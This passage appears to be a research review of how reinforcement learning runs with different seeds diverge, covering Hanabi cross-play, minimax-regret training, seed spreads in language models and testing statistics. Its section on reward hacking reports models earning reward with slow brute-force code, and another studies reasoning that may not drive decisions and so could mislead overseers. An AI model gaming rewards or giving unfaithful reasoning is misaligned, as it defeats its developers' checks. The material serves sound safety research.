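The drop to 2.52 was not entirely due to seeds. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents per method, three seeds for each of four network designs, so only 24 of the 132 cross-play pairings had the same design. Scores can't be negative, so even if every other pairing had scored zero, those 24 would have averaged at most

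2.52 × 132 / 24 ≈ 13.9

points. Changing only the seed therefore cost these agents at least 10 points on average. The cost can be smaller with other methods. An earlier self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, although Hu and colleagues had picked that agent for its good cross-play.

Their remedy, other-play, uses the symmetry of the game. The five colors are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them differently for each player during training, and a convention tied to a particular color stops working. Ordinary self-play maximizes the return J(π₁, π₂) of two players' policies, while other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ of the colors.

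In a simpler game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so agents from different runs rarely match. Other-play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one both players can single out without agreeing beforehand.

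The table compares Hanabi scores within and between runs. The SAD figures come from Hu and colleagues. The auxiliary task trains the agent to predict whether each of its cards is playable. The other figures are for IPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with other runs |
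|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 |
| IPPO with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 24.43. An entropy bonus rewards a policy for keeping its actions random. A large enough bonus can produce policies that treat interchangeable colors alike, and in Hanabi it almost eliminated the difference between runs.

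Agents that coordinate well with agents from other runs don't necessarily coordinate well with people. When paired with bots trained on human games, the high-entropy agents scored 11.64, no better than the 13.60 of ordinary IPPO. But in Hu and colleagues' test with 20 human players, the players averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Large differences between runs remain in other games. On six layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2, self-play agents' average scores ranged from 145 to 195 when paired with themselves and from −81 to 40 when paired with agents from other seeds. In the simplest version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, the entropy bonus raised the cross-play score only from 1.6 to 4.1, while the self-play score stayed at 7.5.

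Chirra and colleagues largely closed these gaps with coding agents, language models that write a policy as a program, test it and revise it. Each run started in a new session without access to the others. In the same version of Yokai, policies written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 when paired with themselves and 7.3 when paired with each other. These policies were less independent than separately trained agents because the same language model wrote them all. Chirra and colleagues note that the model's shared knowledge may have helped the policies coordinate. But policies written by different language models also cooperated well.

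### Choosing levels by regret

If two goals earn the same reward on most training levels, designers can add levels that tell them apart, as the 2% of random coins did in CoinRun. They may not know which levels those are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used an adversary to find them. Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short on a level:

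regret = best possible return on the level − agent's return on it

Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax regret training minimizes the highest regret an adversary can produce by choosing the levels.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of mazes. A policy that always runs to that corner loses nothing in those mazes and at most 1 point in each of the others, so its average shortfall, or regret, is at most 0.01. Training is never exact, so it could easily stop at such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the regret that training tolerates. An adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the policy's regret could be close to 1. They also prove that if a policy is within ε of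 the minimax-regret optimum, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. This result assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.

The experiments tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, cheese was usually in the corner, and in another, it was usually on a dish. The third was based on an earlier task by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents rewarded for opening chests learned to collect more keys than they could use. In the corner and key tasks, agents given ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1%.

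In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest method, ACCEL, edits high-regret levels to make similar ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it the exact best return for each level, it was highly robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

In practice the best possible return is usually unknown, so the researchers also estimated it from the highest return any agent achieved on the level during training. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on the key task. Agents seldom achieve a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret is too low on the levels that matter.

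An adversary also needs a way to reach levels that distinguish the goals. The original CoinRun training had none. In the grid worlds, ACCEL could overcome this lack only when its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

As with the color channels, the input encoding affected generalization in the dish task. The agent's input represented the dish in six channels and the cheese in one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave each object a single channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few levels that distinguished the two goals. Extra channels for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that misgeneralized, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

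They report average returns over several seeds (eight in the corner task), which only partly show whether the remedy makes goals more consistent between runs. If the average is close to the maximum, the runs must largely agree, because one run in eight that always missed the cheese would lower the average by an eighth. The regret-based methods come close to the maximum at some proportions of distinguishing levels where ordinary training fails. An intermediate average could mean that half the runs always find the cheese or that every run finds it half the time.

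Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mapped performance in one maze for every possible position of the cheese, but only for the first of the eight seeds. Some agents had blind spots, cheese positions where they did badly even though they did well at nearby ones. A map from one seed can't show whether the other seven runs had blind spots in the same places.

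## Run-to-run differences in language models trained with reinforcement learning

Most of the game-playing and robot agents started from random weights. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and usually then on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), so every reinforcement learning run can start from the same checkpoint. In most published repeats, runs with different seeds ended within one or two percentage points of each other in accuracy, but some differed much more in behavior that the reward did not measure.

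Many of these projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of *G* answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In its simplest form, the advantage of answer *i* is its score minus the group's average:

advantage = *r_i* − (*r*₁ + … + *r_G*)/*G*

If every answer in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

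### What the seed still controls

*WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to find the right place to click on a computer screen, describes its seeds in unusual detail. Its three runs started from byte-identical checkpoints. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts were drawn from a larger pool, their order, and the random sampling of answers. Testing was deterministic, so any difference in the results came from training. The best and worst runs differed by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on the three test sets.

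Other projects vary fewer things between runs. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to carry out machine learning projects, and their seeds changed only the task order and the sampled answers. The seeds also changed only these two things in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), which used a 9-billion-parameter model that reasons about images.

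Runs that update a shared checkpoint directly all start from the same weights, so random initialization doesn't make them differ. But many projects leave the checkpoint's weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights arranged in pairs of matrices. In the standard version, one matrix in each pair starts with random values and the other with zeros, so all runs give the same answers at first but can learn differently from the same data.

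Timing can also make runs differ. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write code, using some processors to generate answers while others updated the weights. In such a system, small delays can change which version of the model generates a given answer, even when the seed is fixed.

Starting from the same checkpoint seems to keep runs closer together. When Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of robot policies from different runs, the blends often failed. Zheng and colleagues blended pairs of language models that started from one checkpoint and were trained with different rewards, and the blends solved about as many hard problems as the unblended models. Because the starting weights were identical and the updates were small, the models probably stayed in the same region of the return landscape.

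A model's prior competence also weakens the feedback loop that makes runs of other agents diverge. If a model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight answers contain both successes and failures, so nearly every run learns from the problem. If the model solves it 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain both, so luck still matters for problems at the edge of the model's ability.

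### Spreads in accuracy

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) repeated its training on math problems with models of two sizes. The table compares its results with those of three other projects, all with three seeds per method. Ranges in the table cover the different rewards or training methods that a project tried.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Test | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
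|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion | Programming problems | 0.2–0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | Programming problems | 0.7–1.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | 35 billion | Machine learning projects | 0.6–1.0 |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 9 billion | Average of 14 visual benchmarks | 0.3 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion | Average of six math benchmarks | 0.4 |
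| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion | Average of six math benchmarks | 0.5–0.6 |

These spreads are far smaller than the 11 points that Tanaka and Mahmood measured for PPO on control tasks, also on a scale of 0 to 100. Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to the seed. But their two models also differed in pretraining and fine-tuning, and the math models varied by similar amounts at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

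Some of the consistency between runs comes from averaging over benchmarks. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six math benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On AIME24 alone, which has 30 competition problems, they scored between 24.2% and 26.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Each model answered every problem 16 times, and for that many answers the usual formula gives up to 2 points of test noise. The differences in AIME24 scores could therefore be due to test noise alone, rather than to differences between the trained models.

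The spread also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The measure pass@*k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with GRPO and three seeds:

| Seed | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 44.4% |

The run that scored lowest with one attempt per problem scored highest with 256 attempts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 90 problems, so the 4.5-point gap at pass@256 amounts to four problems.

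The paper's main experiment also used seed 42. With that seed, the paper's new method scored 1.0 point higher than GRPO at pass@1, but with the other two seeds it scored 0.1 and 0.5 points lower. At pass@256, it scored higher than GRPO with all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points.

The results from Yu and colleagues seem more consistent than test noise should allow. They tested each agent on 250 attempts at familiar kinds of tasks and 100 attempts at tasks with new data sources or targets. If the attempts were independent, test noise alone would have a standard deviation of about 3 points on the first set and 5 on the second, yet the agents' scores varied by 1 point or less. This estimate probably overstates the noise, as it does for a fixed set of game levels, because every agent faced the same tasks with the same evaluation seeds.

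### Two estimates near five points

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on a small budget, gives a standard deviation between runs of about 5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs per method, and Verma concludes that most reported gains of this size would fail such a test.

The book's own records suggest that the figure describes test noise. They list scores on 30 AIME problems, mostly with four seeds per model, and the six standard deviations based on four seeds average 4.7 points. Two of the six, 4.1 and 3.2 points, are for base models that had not been through Verma's reinforcement learning. A fixed checkpoint can't vary with the training seed, so these must come from repeated tests with new random draws. Verma also writes that one training method varied about three times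 as much between seeds as another, which matches two entries in the same records, 8.5 and 2.9 points.

A test that scores one answer to each of 30 problems normally has several points of noise. Verma warns readers not to use test noise to calculate how many training runs they need, but the 5-point figure seems to be test noise used in that way. If so, it doesn't contradict the half-point spreads, which come from separately trained models and much larger tests. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting one experiment that repeats the training and another that repeats only the test.

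A second large estimate does come from separate training runs, but they used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught language models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data. The models always gave their most likely answer, so the test added no random noise.

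| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of a typical reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The average scores of the three runs spanned 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Two runs did almost equally well and one did much worse. The range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. They also report that, in one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements a model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model started answering "unknown" instead. Starting from the same pretrained checkpoint therefore does not guarantee consistent results.

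Reinforcement learning may correct some of these differences. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos later trained one of their models with rewards for verifiable answers, the share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%. A reward that penalizes a failure pushes every run away from it, which could be one reason accuracy varies so little between reinforcement learning runs.

Published spreads can also leave out variation from earlier stages. Yu and colleagues note that all their seeds started from one fine-tuned checkpoint, so the results measure only the variability of the reinforcement learning stage. Repeating the fine-tuning as well might produce a much wider spread.

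### Reward hacking across seeds

Zheng and colleagues measured how much seeds affect a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. Their models wrote programs for competition problems that require correct and efficient code. Under a strict reward, a program had to pass every test. A loose reward used only tests with inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, so slow brute-force programs could also earn it.

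They trained three 32-billion-parameter models with each reward and tested them all on the full set of tests. The models' overall solve rates were nearly identical, 61.7% with the loose reward and 61.6% with the strict one. On hard problems, however, they failed in different ways:

| Outcome on hard problems | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Program exceeded the time or memory limit | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
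| Program gave a wrong answer or crashed | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The "±" is the standard deviation between seeds. The loose reward doubled the rate of slow programs, and the seed changed it only slightly. With ten answers to each of about 120 hard problems, test noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the runs may not have differed at all in how often they wrote slow programs. Under the strict reward, the spread of 3.3 points in wrong answers is more than twice the expected noise, so those runs probably did differ in how often they wrote incorrect programs, although their overall solve rates varied by only 0.2 points.

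Exceeding a time limit is an imperfect sign of reward hacking, because a slow program may also contain a bug. Zheng and colleagues reran the slow programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. They reclassified 5% to 32% of the programs as incorrect, depending on the setting, but the looser rewards still led to more slow programs.

In this experiment the reward clearly mattered more than the seed, but the reward also depended directly on the behavior being measured. A program that is too slow for the strict tests gets no reward, so training on them favors faster code in every run. Seeds can matter more for behaviors that don't affect the reward.

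### Faithful reasoning in *Why2Speak*

The 8-billion-parameter model in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) follows a group conversation, writes out its reasoning, and then decides whether to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent studied whether the written reasoning influences the decision. If it doesn't, people who read the reasoning to check on the model could be misled.

A simple test is to cut the reasoning off halfway and check whether the decision changes. But the model also behaves differently when its usual format is disrupted, whatever the text says. Mendi and Bent therefore added a second condition, in which neutral filler of the same length replaced the reasoning, and calculated

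dependence gap = share of decisions changed by filler − share changed by cutting the reasoning in half

Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting the reasoning to its first half changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points. The model kept its original decision more often with half of its real reasoning than with filler, so the content of the reasoning had some effect.

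They then trained the model with two rewards, using three seeds for each. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness reward added a 30% bonus for a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 | 0.091 |
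| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 | 0.024 |

Each of the six gaps is statistically significant on its own, with p-values of 0.02 or less. A researcher who trained only the first accuracy run would have reported that the content of the reasoning supports the model's decisions, while one who trained only the second would have reported the opposite.

The significance tests compare decisions on many conversations within one trained model, so they show how that model behaves but not what training on the reward tends to produce. The p-values imply a test error of about 0.02 for each gap, so the spread of 0.091 between accuracy runs is mostly a real difference between models. The faithfulness runs varied by about as much as test error alone would produce.

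The mean gap was 0.056 larger with the faithfulness reward, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.15 to +0.27. If only one model had been trained with each reward, the faithfulness model would have had the larger gap in six of the nine possible pairings, the smaller gap in two, and an equal gap in one. Mendi and Bent conclude that the bonus did not measurably improve faithfulness. They argue that comparisons of rewards should treat the training run, not the test example, as the unit of evidence.

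The faithfulness runs look more consistent, but that could also be chance. If both rewards produced equally variable runs with normally distributed gaps, the two sets of three would differ in variability by at least this much about 13% of the time.

The training method may help explain why the accuracy runs diverged. In the original setup, all the answers in about 15 of every 16 groups received the same score, so the model learned nothing from those groups. With 16 prompts per update and 150 updates, each run learned from only about 150 groups, and the results could have depended heavily on which prompts those were. Mendi and Bent later changed the settings so that only about 3 in 16 groups had identical scores. The model's decisions did not improve, and they did not report whether the dependence gap became more consistent.

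The accuracy reward also depends only on whether the decision is right, not on the reasoning. This is another case of underspecification, because a model that relies on its reasoning can earn the same reward as one that ignores it.

### How much three seeds can show

Three runs are enough to establish a large effect. Yu and colleagues' new training method succeeded on 68.7% of familiar tasks, versus 47.9% for training on final outcomes alone, and its worst run did far better than the other method's best. It is similarly clear that slow programs doubled under a loose reward.

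Smaller gains are harder to establish from a few runs. In the visual reasoning experiment, the new method beat its baseline by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points on the three seeds. These differences are all positive and fairly similar, but the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is wide, from 1.6 to 4.7 points. With only three differences, the interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, compared with about two when there are many runs. *DyJR* (2026) reports gains of 1.5 and 2.3 points over two other methods, also from three runs each, but omits significance tests because three runs give only a limited estimate of the variability.

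Using the same seeds for both methods may or may not make the measured gains more consistent. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the gains at 1.5 billion parameters were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which varied much less than either method's own scores. In the visual reasoning experiment, the gains varied slightly more than they would have if the paired runs had been unrelated. Three pairs are too few to tell why the two experiments differed.

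A standard deviation calculated from three runs is very uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, so a measured standard deviation of 0.5 points is compatible with a true one of 3 points.

Combining experiments gives a better estimate of the spread between runs. *The Illusion of Diversity*, *Bringing Value Models Back* and the visual reasoning paper report eight sets of three runs, with each run scored by its average over several benchmarks. Assuming all eight sets have the same true spread, the estimate is about 0.4 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.65. This is good evidence that the average accuracy of these models usually varies little between runs. However, several of these sets were run to check whether a new method's gain was robust, and researchers may be less likely to publish a check that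 fails.

Rare failures remain the biggest gap in the evidence, because three runs would usually miss a failure that affects one run in ten. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one poor run out of three, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. More runs would narrow this range, but each can take a lot of computation. One of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or more than 11,000 GPU-hours.

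## What a few runs can show about learned behavior

When one run takes thousands of GPU-hours, developers have only a few agents to examine, and often just one. What they can conclude depends on whether they want to describe the training procedure or a single agent it produced.

### Procedures and agents

A training procedure may usually produce agents that seek the coin, but a particular agent may not seek it. If 90% of runs produce agents that seek the coin, a developer may still deploy an agent from the other 10%. An agent may also seek the coin even though most runs of the same procedure produce agents that don't.

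Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction for language models in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training text. They tested how accurately each model worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured its gender bias by how strongly its associations of occupations with men or women correlated with US employment statistics. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported a slight bias or a strong one.

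Across the 25 models, further training on text with randomly swapped pronouns reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). The treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so some were more biased than some untreated ones. Anyone who plans to use one treated model has to measure that model's bias.

A large number of runs does not make up for a small test. Sellam and colleagues also compared two ways of using the swapped text. The p-value was 0.005 when they accounted only for differences between runs, but rose to 0.13 when they also accounted for the test covering only 60 occupations.

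### The arithmetic of rare behaviors

A claim about a procedure needs many runs because a few will usually include no example of a rare behavior. If a fraction *q* of runs have the behavior, the chance that *n* independent runs all lack it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Share of runs with the behavior | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
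|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 1% | 18% | about 1,500 |

The formula assumes that the test always detects the behavior in an agent that has it. If the test detects it only half the time, *q* is effectively halved and the number of runs needed roughly doubles.

A single sighting is also weak evidence of how common a behavior is. Agent-439 was the only one of 512 maze agents with its particular preference, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

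If no run shows the behavior, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that satisfies (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If five runs show no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 45%. Even if 45% of all runs failed, five runs would all avoid failure about 5% of the time. Ten runs without a failure lower the limit to 26%, and 100 lower it to 3%. For large *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*.

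The same formula applies to tests of one agent, with test levels in place of runs. If an agent makes no mistakes on 300 randomly drawn levels, the experimenter can rule out a failure rate above 1%, but only for that agent and on levels of that kind.

### Testing one agent

To find out which goal an agent has learned, a tester needs levels where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the rival goal falls short of optimal on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the intended one.

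Even on a level that can tell the right goal from the wrong one, an agent with the wrong goal may succeed by accident, so the test needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end collected it in 59.1% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, so the trained agent's result is little evidence that it was seeking the coin. Its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck could explain the difference.

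To separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as goal misgeneralization only if the agent reached the end of the level without the coin, not if it died or got stuck first.

The tester also has to know what the right action is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer can't grade a test on that code. Testers could plant faults themselves, but an agent might handle those differently from natural ones.

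### The single-deployment objection

Runs from other seeds can matter even to a developer who will release only one agent. Users will never encounter the other agents, so those runs would be irrelevant if tests covered every situation the released agent will face. Tests rarely can, so developers also infer from training that an agent that earned high reward for collecting coins will keep collecting them in situations nobody tested.

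Disagreement between runs undermines the argument that a deployed agent must have learned the right goal because it earned high reward in training. Two agents might earn the same training reward, yet in a new level one goes to the coin while the other competently runs past it. If high reward guaranteed coin-seeking, both would have gone to the coin. Whichever of the two is deployed, its training reward can't show which goal it learned.

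Some invented numbers show how the other runs help in judging the deployed one. If 60 of 100 equally rewarded agents seek the coin, a developer who knows only the deployed agent's reward should put the chance that it seeks the coin at about 60%. If the agent then passes a test that all coin-seekers pass and 10% of the others pass by luck, the chance rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 94%

Without the other runs, the developer would not know how much doubt the test had to remove.

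Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training environments they call ambiguous, in which two different goals have the same optimal policies throughout training. If a training method can produce any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Real training methods produce some solutions more often than others, and repeated runs can help estimate how often each one appears.

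Some disagreements between runs are harmless. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three agents from identical training runs that controlled a simulated cheetah. One started with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. The reward didn't specify a gait, and all three gaits served the intended goal of running. A disagreement is a warning about safety only if at least one of the behaviors is unacceptable, the difference is larger than test noise, and the agents' training rewards are truly equal.

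The objection also depends on the developer training only once, but developers often retrain an agent after changing the reward or fixing a bug. Hussing and colleagues point out that safety testing becomes unreliable when identical training can produce different behavior. Tests of the old agent then give little assurance about its replacement.

### Agreement on the wrong goal

If runs learn different goals, the reward did not fully determine the goal, but runs that agree may still have learned the wrong one. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues' agents generally ignored the coin, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated this result separately in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Training with new seeds had not corrected the mistake, but when they varied the levels by spreading coins over the rightmost 20%, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

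Neural networks also tend to rely on the simplest pattern that predicts the answer. The 2020 paper *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* tested this with artificial data. When several patterns were equally simple, networks with different initial weights relied on different ones. When one pattern was simpler but less reliable, every network relied on it exclusively, and they all made mistakes on the same examples.

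*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports a similar result for images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. The networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, and changing the seed did not change this. Training several models with an added objective to differ from each other uncovered other patterns. Both papers studied supervised learning, but "go right" may likewise be simpler to learn than "find the coin". A tester looking for rival goals might therefore learn more from agents trained to differ than from a few extra seeds.

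Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared mistakes in language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two judges trained with GRPO from the same model, with different seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24. To express how much independent information a group of *n* judges provides, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of judges from the average correlation ρ:

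effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.37, five judges give about as much information as two independent ones. Adding the judge with the second seed to a larger group increased the effective number by only 0.11. The formula applies to the precision of the average error rate and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. But because of this correlation, agreement among five runs is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges.

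Developers can also deliberately make runs agree. Hussing and colleagues start from policies that choose each action with probability proportional to e^(*Q*/α), where *Q* is the estimated return and the temperature α controls how random the choice is. If two runs' estimates for a situation differ by at most Δ, using the same temperature of at least Δ/κ in both runs keeps the difference between their action probabilities (measured by KL divergence) at or below 2κ. A practical version cut the divergence between runs about 100-fold on 18 control tasks, with little loss of return when well tuned.

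This makes behavior more predictable, but it would not correct a wrong goal that all the runs had learned. It could also hide a problem by removing differences between runs that would have revealed it. Hussing and colleagues note that a policy that never changed would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only alongside another aim such as high return.

### When a second full run is unaffordable

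Developers can repeat only the last stage of training, starting each time from the same checkpoint, as Yu and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. This can save a lot of computation. Each of the 25 BERT models took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips to pretrain, while training five pronoun models on top of one of them took about 20 GPU-hours. But using these repeats to estimate how much behavior varies across the whole training procedure assumes that the earlier stages contribute little to the variation.

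In experiments with BERT, repeating only the last stage of training would have revealed about two-thirds of the disagreement between models. Sellam and colleagues trained the models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on examples where a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. Two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 11.7% of these examples, compared with 18.1% when the pretraining seed also differed.

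For gender bias, it would have revealed much less. Sellam and colleagues averaged the bias over five pronoun models for each pretrained model, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they instead drew groups of five at random from all the pronoun models, the groups' averages had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

Disagreement between repeats of the last stage is enough to show that a result varies from run to run. Mendi and Bent needed only three reinforcement learning runs to find that an estimated effect could change sign. Even if repeats of the last stage agree, full runs might still disagree.

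Researchers can also study many runs of a smaller model or a simpler task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simplified maze that reduced the compute needed for 512 runs from more than 20,000 GPU-hours to about 340. Agents trained in it still typically preferred the yellow gem.

It may not have preserved how often agents deviate from that preference. To apply a failure rate from a small experiment to the large system, a developer has to assume that both have the same possible solutions and reach them about equally often. A smaller network might be unable to learn a solution that a larger one finds easily, and a simple task might allow shortcuts that a richer one rules out. Small experiments are more useful for finding possible failures to test for in the large system than for estimating how often those failures will occur.

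A single run may also contain some information about how much other runs would differ. Hussing and colleagues' agents each have two critics. On tasks where an agent's two critics disagreed more early in training, the critics of separate runs also tended to disagree more (R² = 0.77). With only 18 tasks, the true R² could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9. Part of the relationship may reflect scale, because tasks with larger estimated returns allow larger disagreements both within and between runs.

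Using this measure in place of a second run assumes that the two critics differ in the same way as critics from separate runs. But the two critics learn from the same data, so comparing them can't directly show what would have happened if the agent had explored differently. The measure also concerns estimates of return, and two agents with similar estimates could still pursue different goals in a new situation.

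If none of these substitutes is good enough, researchers can limit their explanation to the agent they examined. They can support a claim such as "This checkpoint finds the goal through the green channel" with good tests of that checkpoint, without a second run. Applying the finding to a deployed agent assumes that it has the same weights as the tested agent. After any further training, the developer has to repeat the tests.
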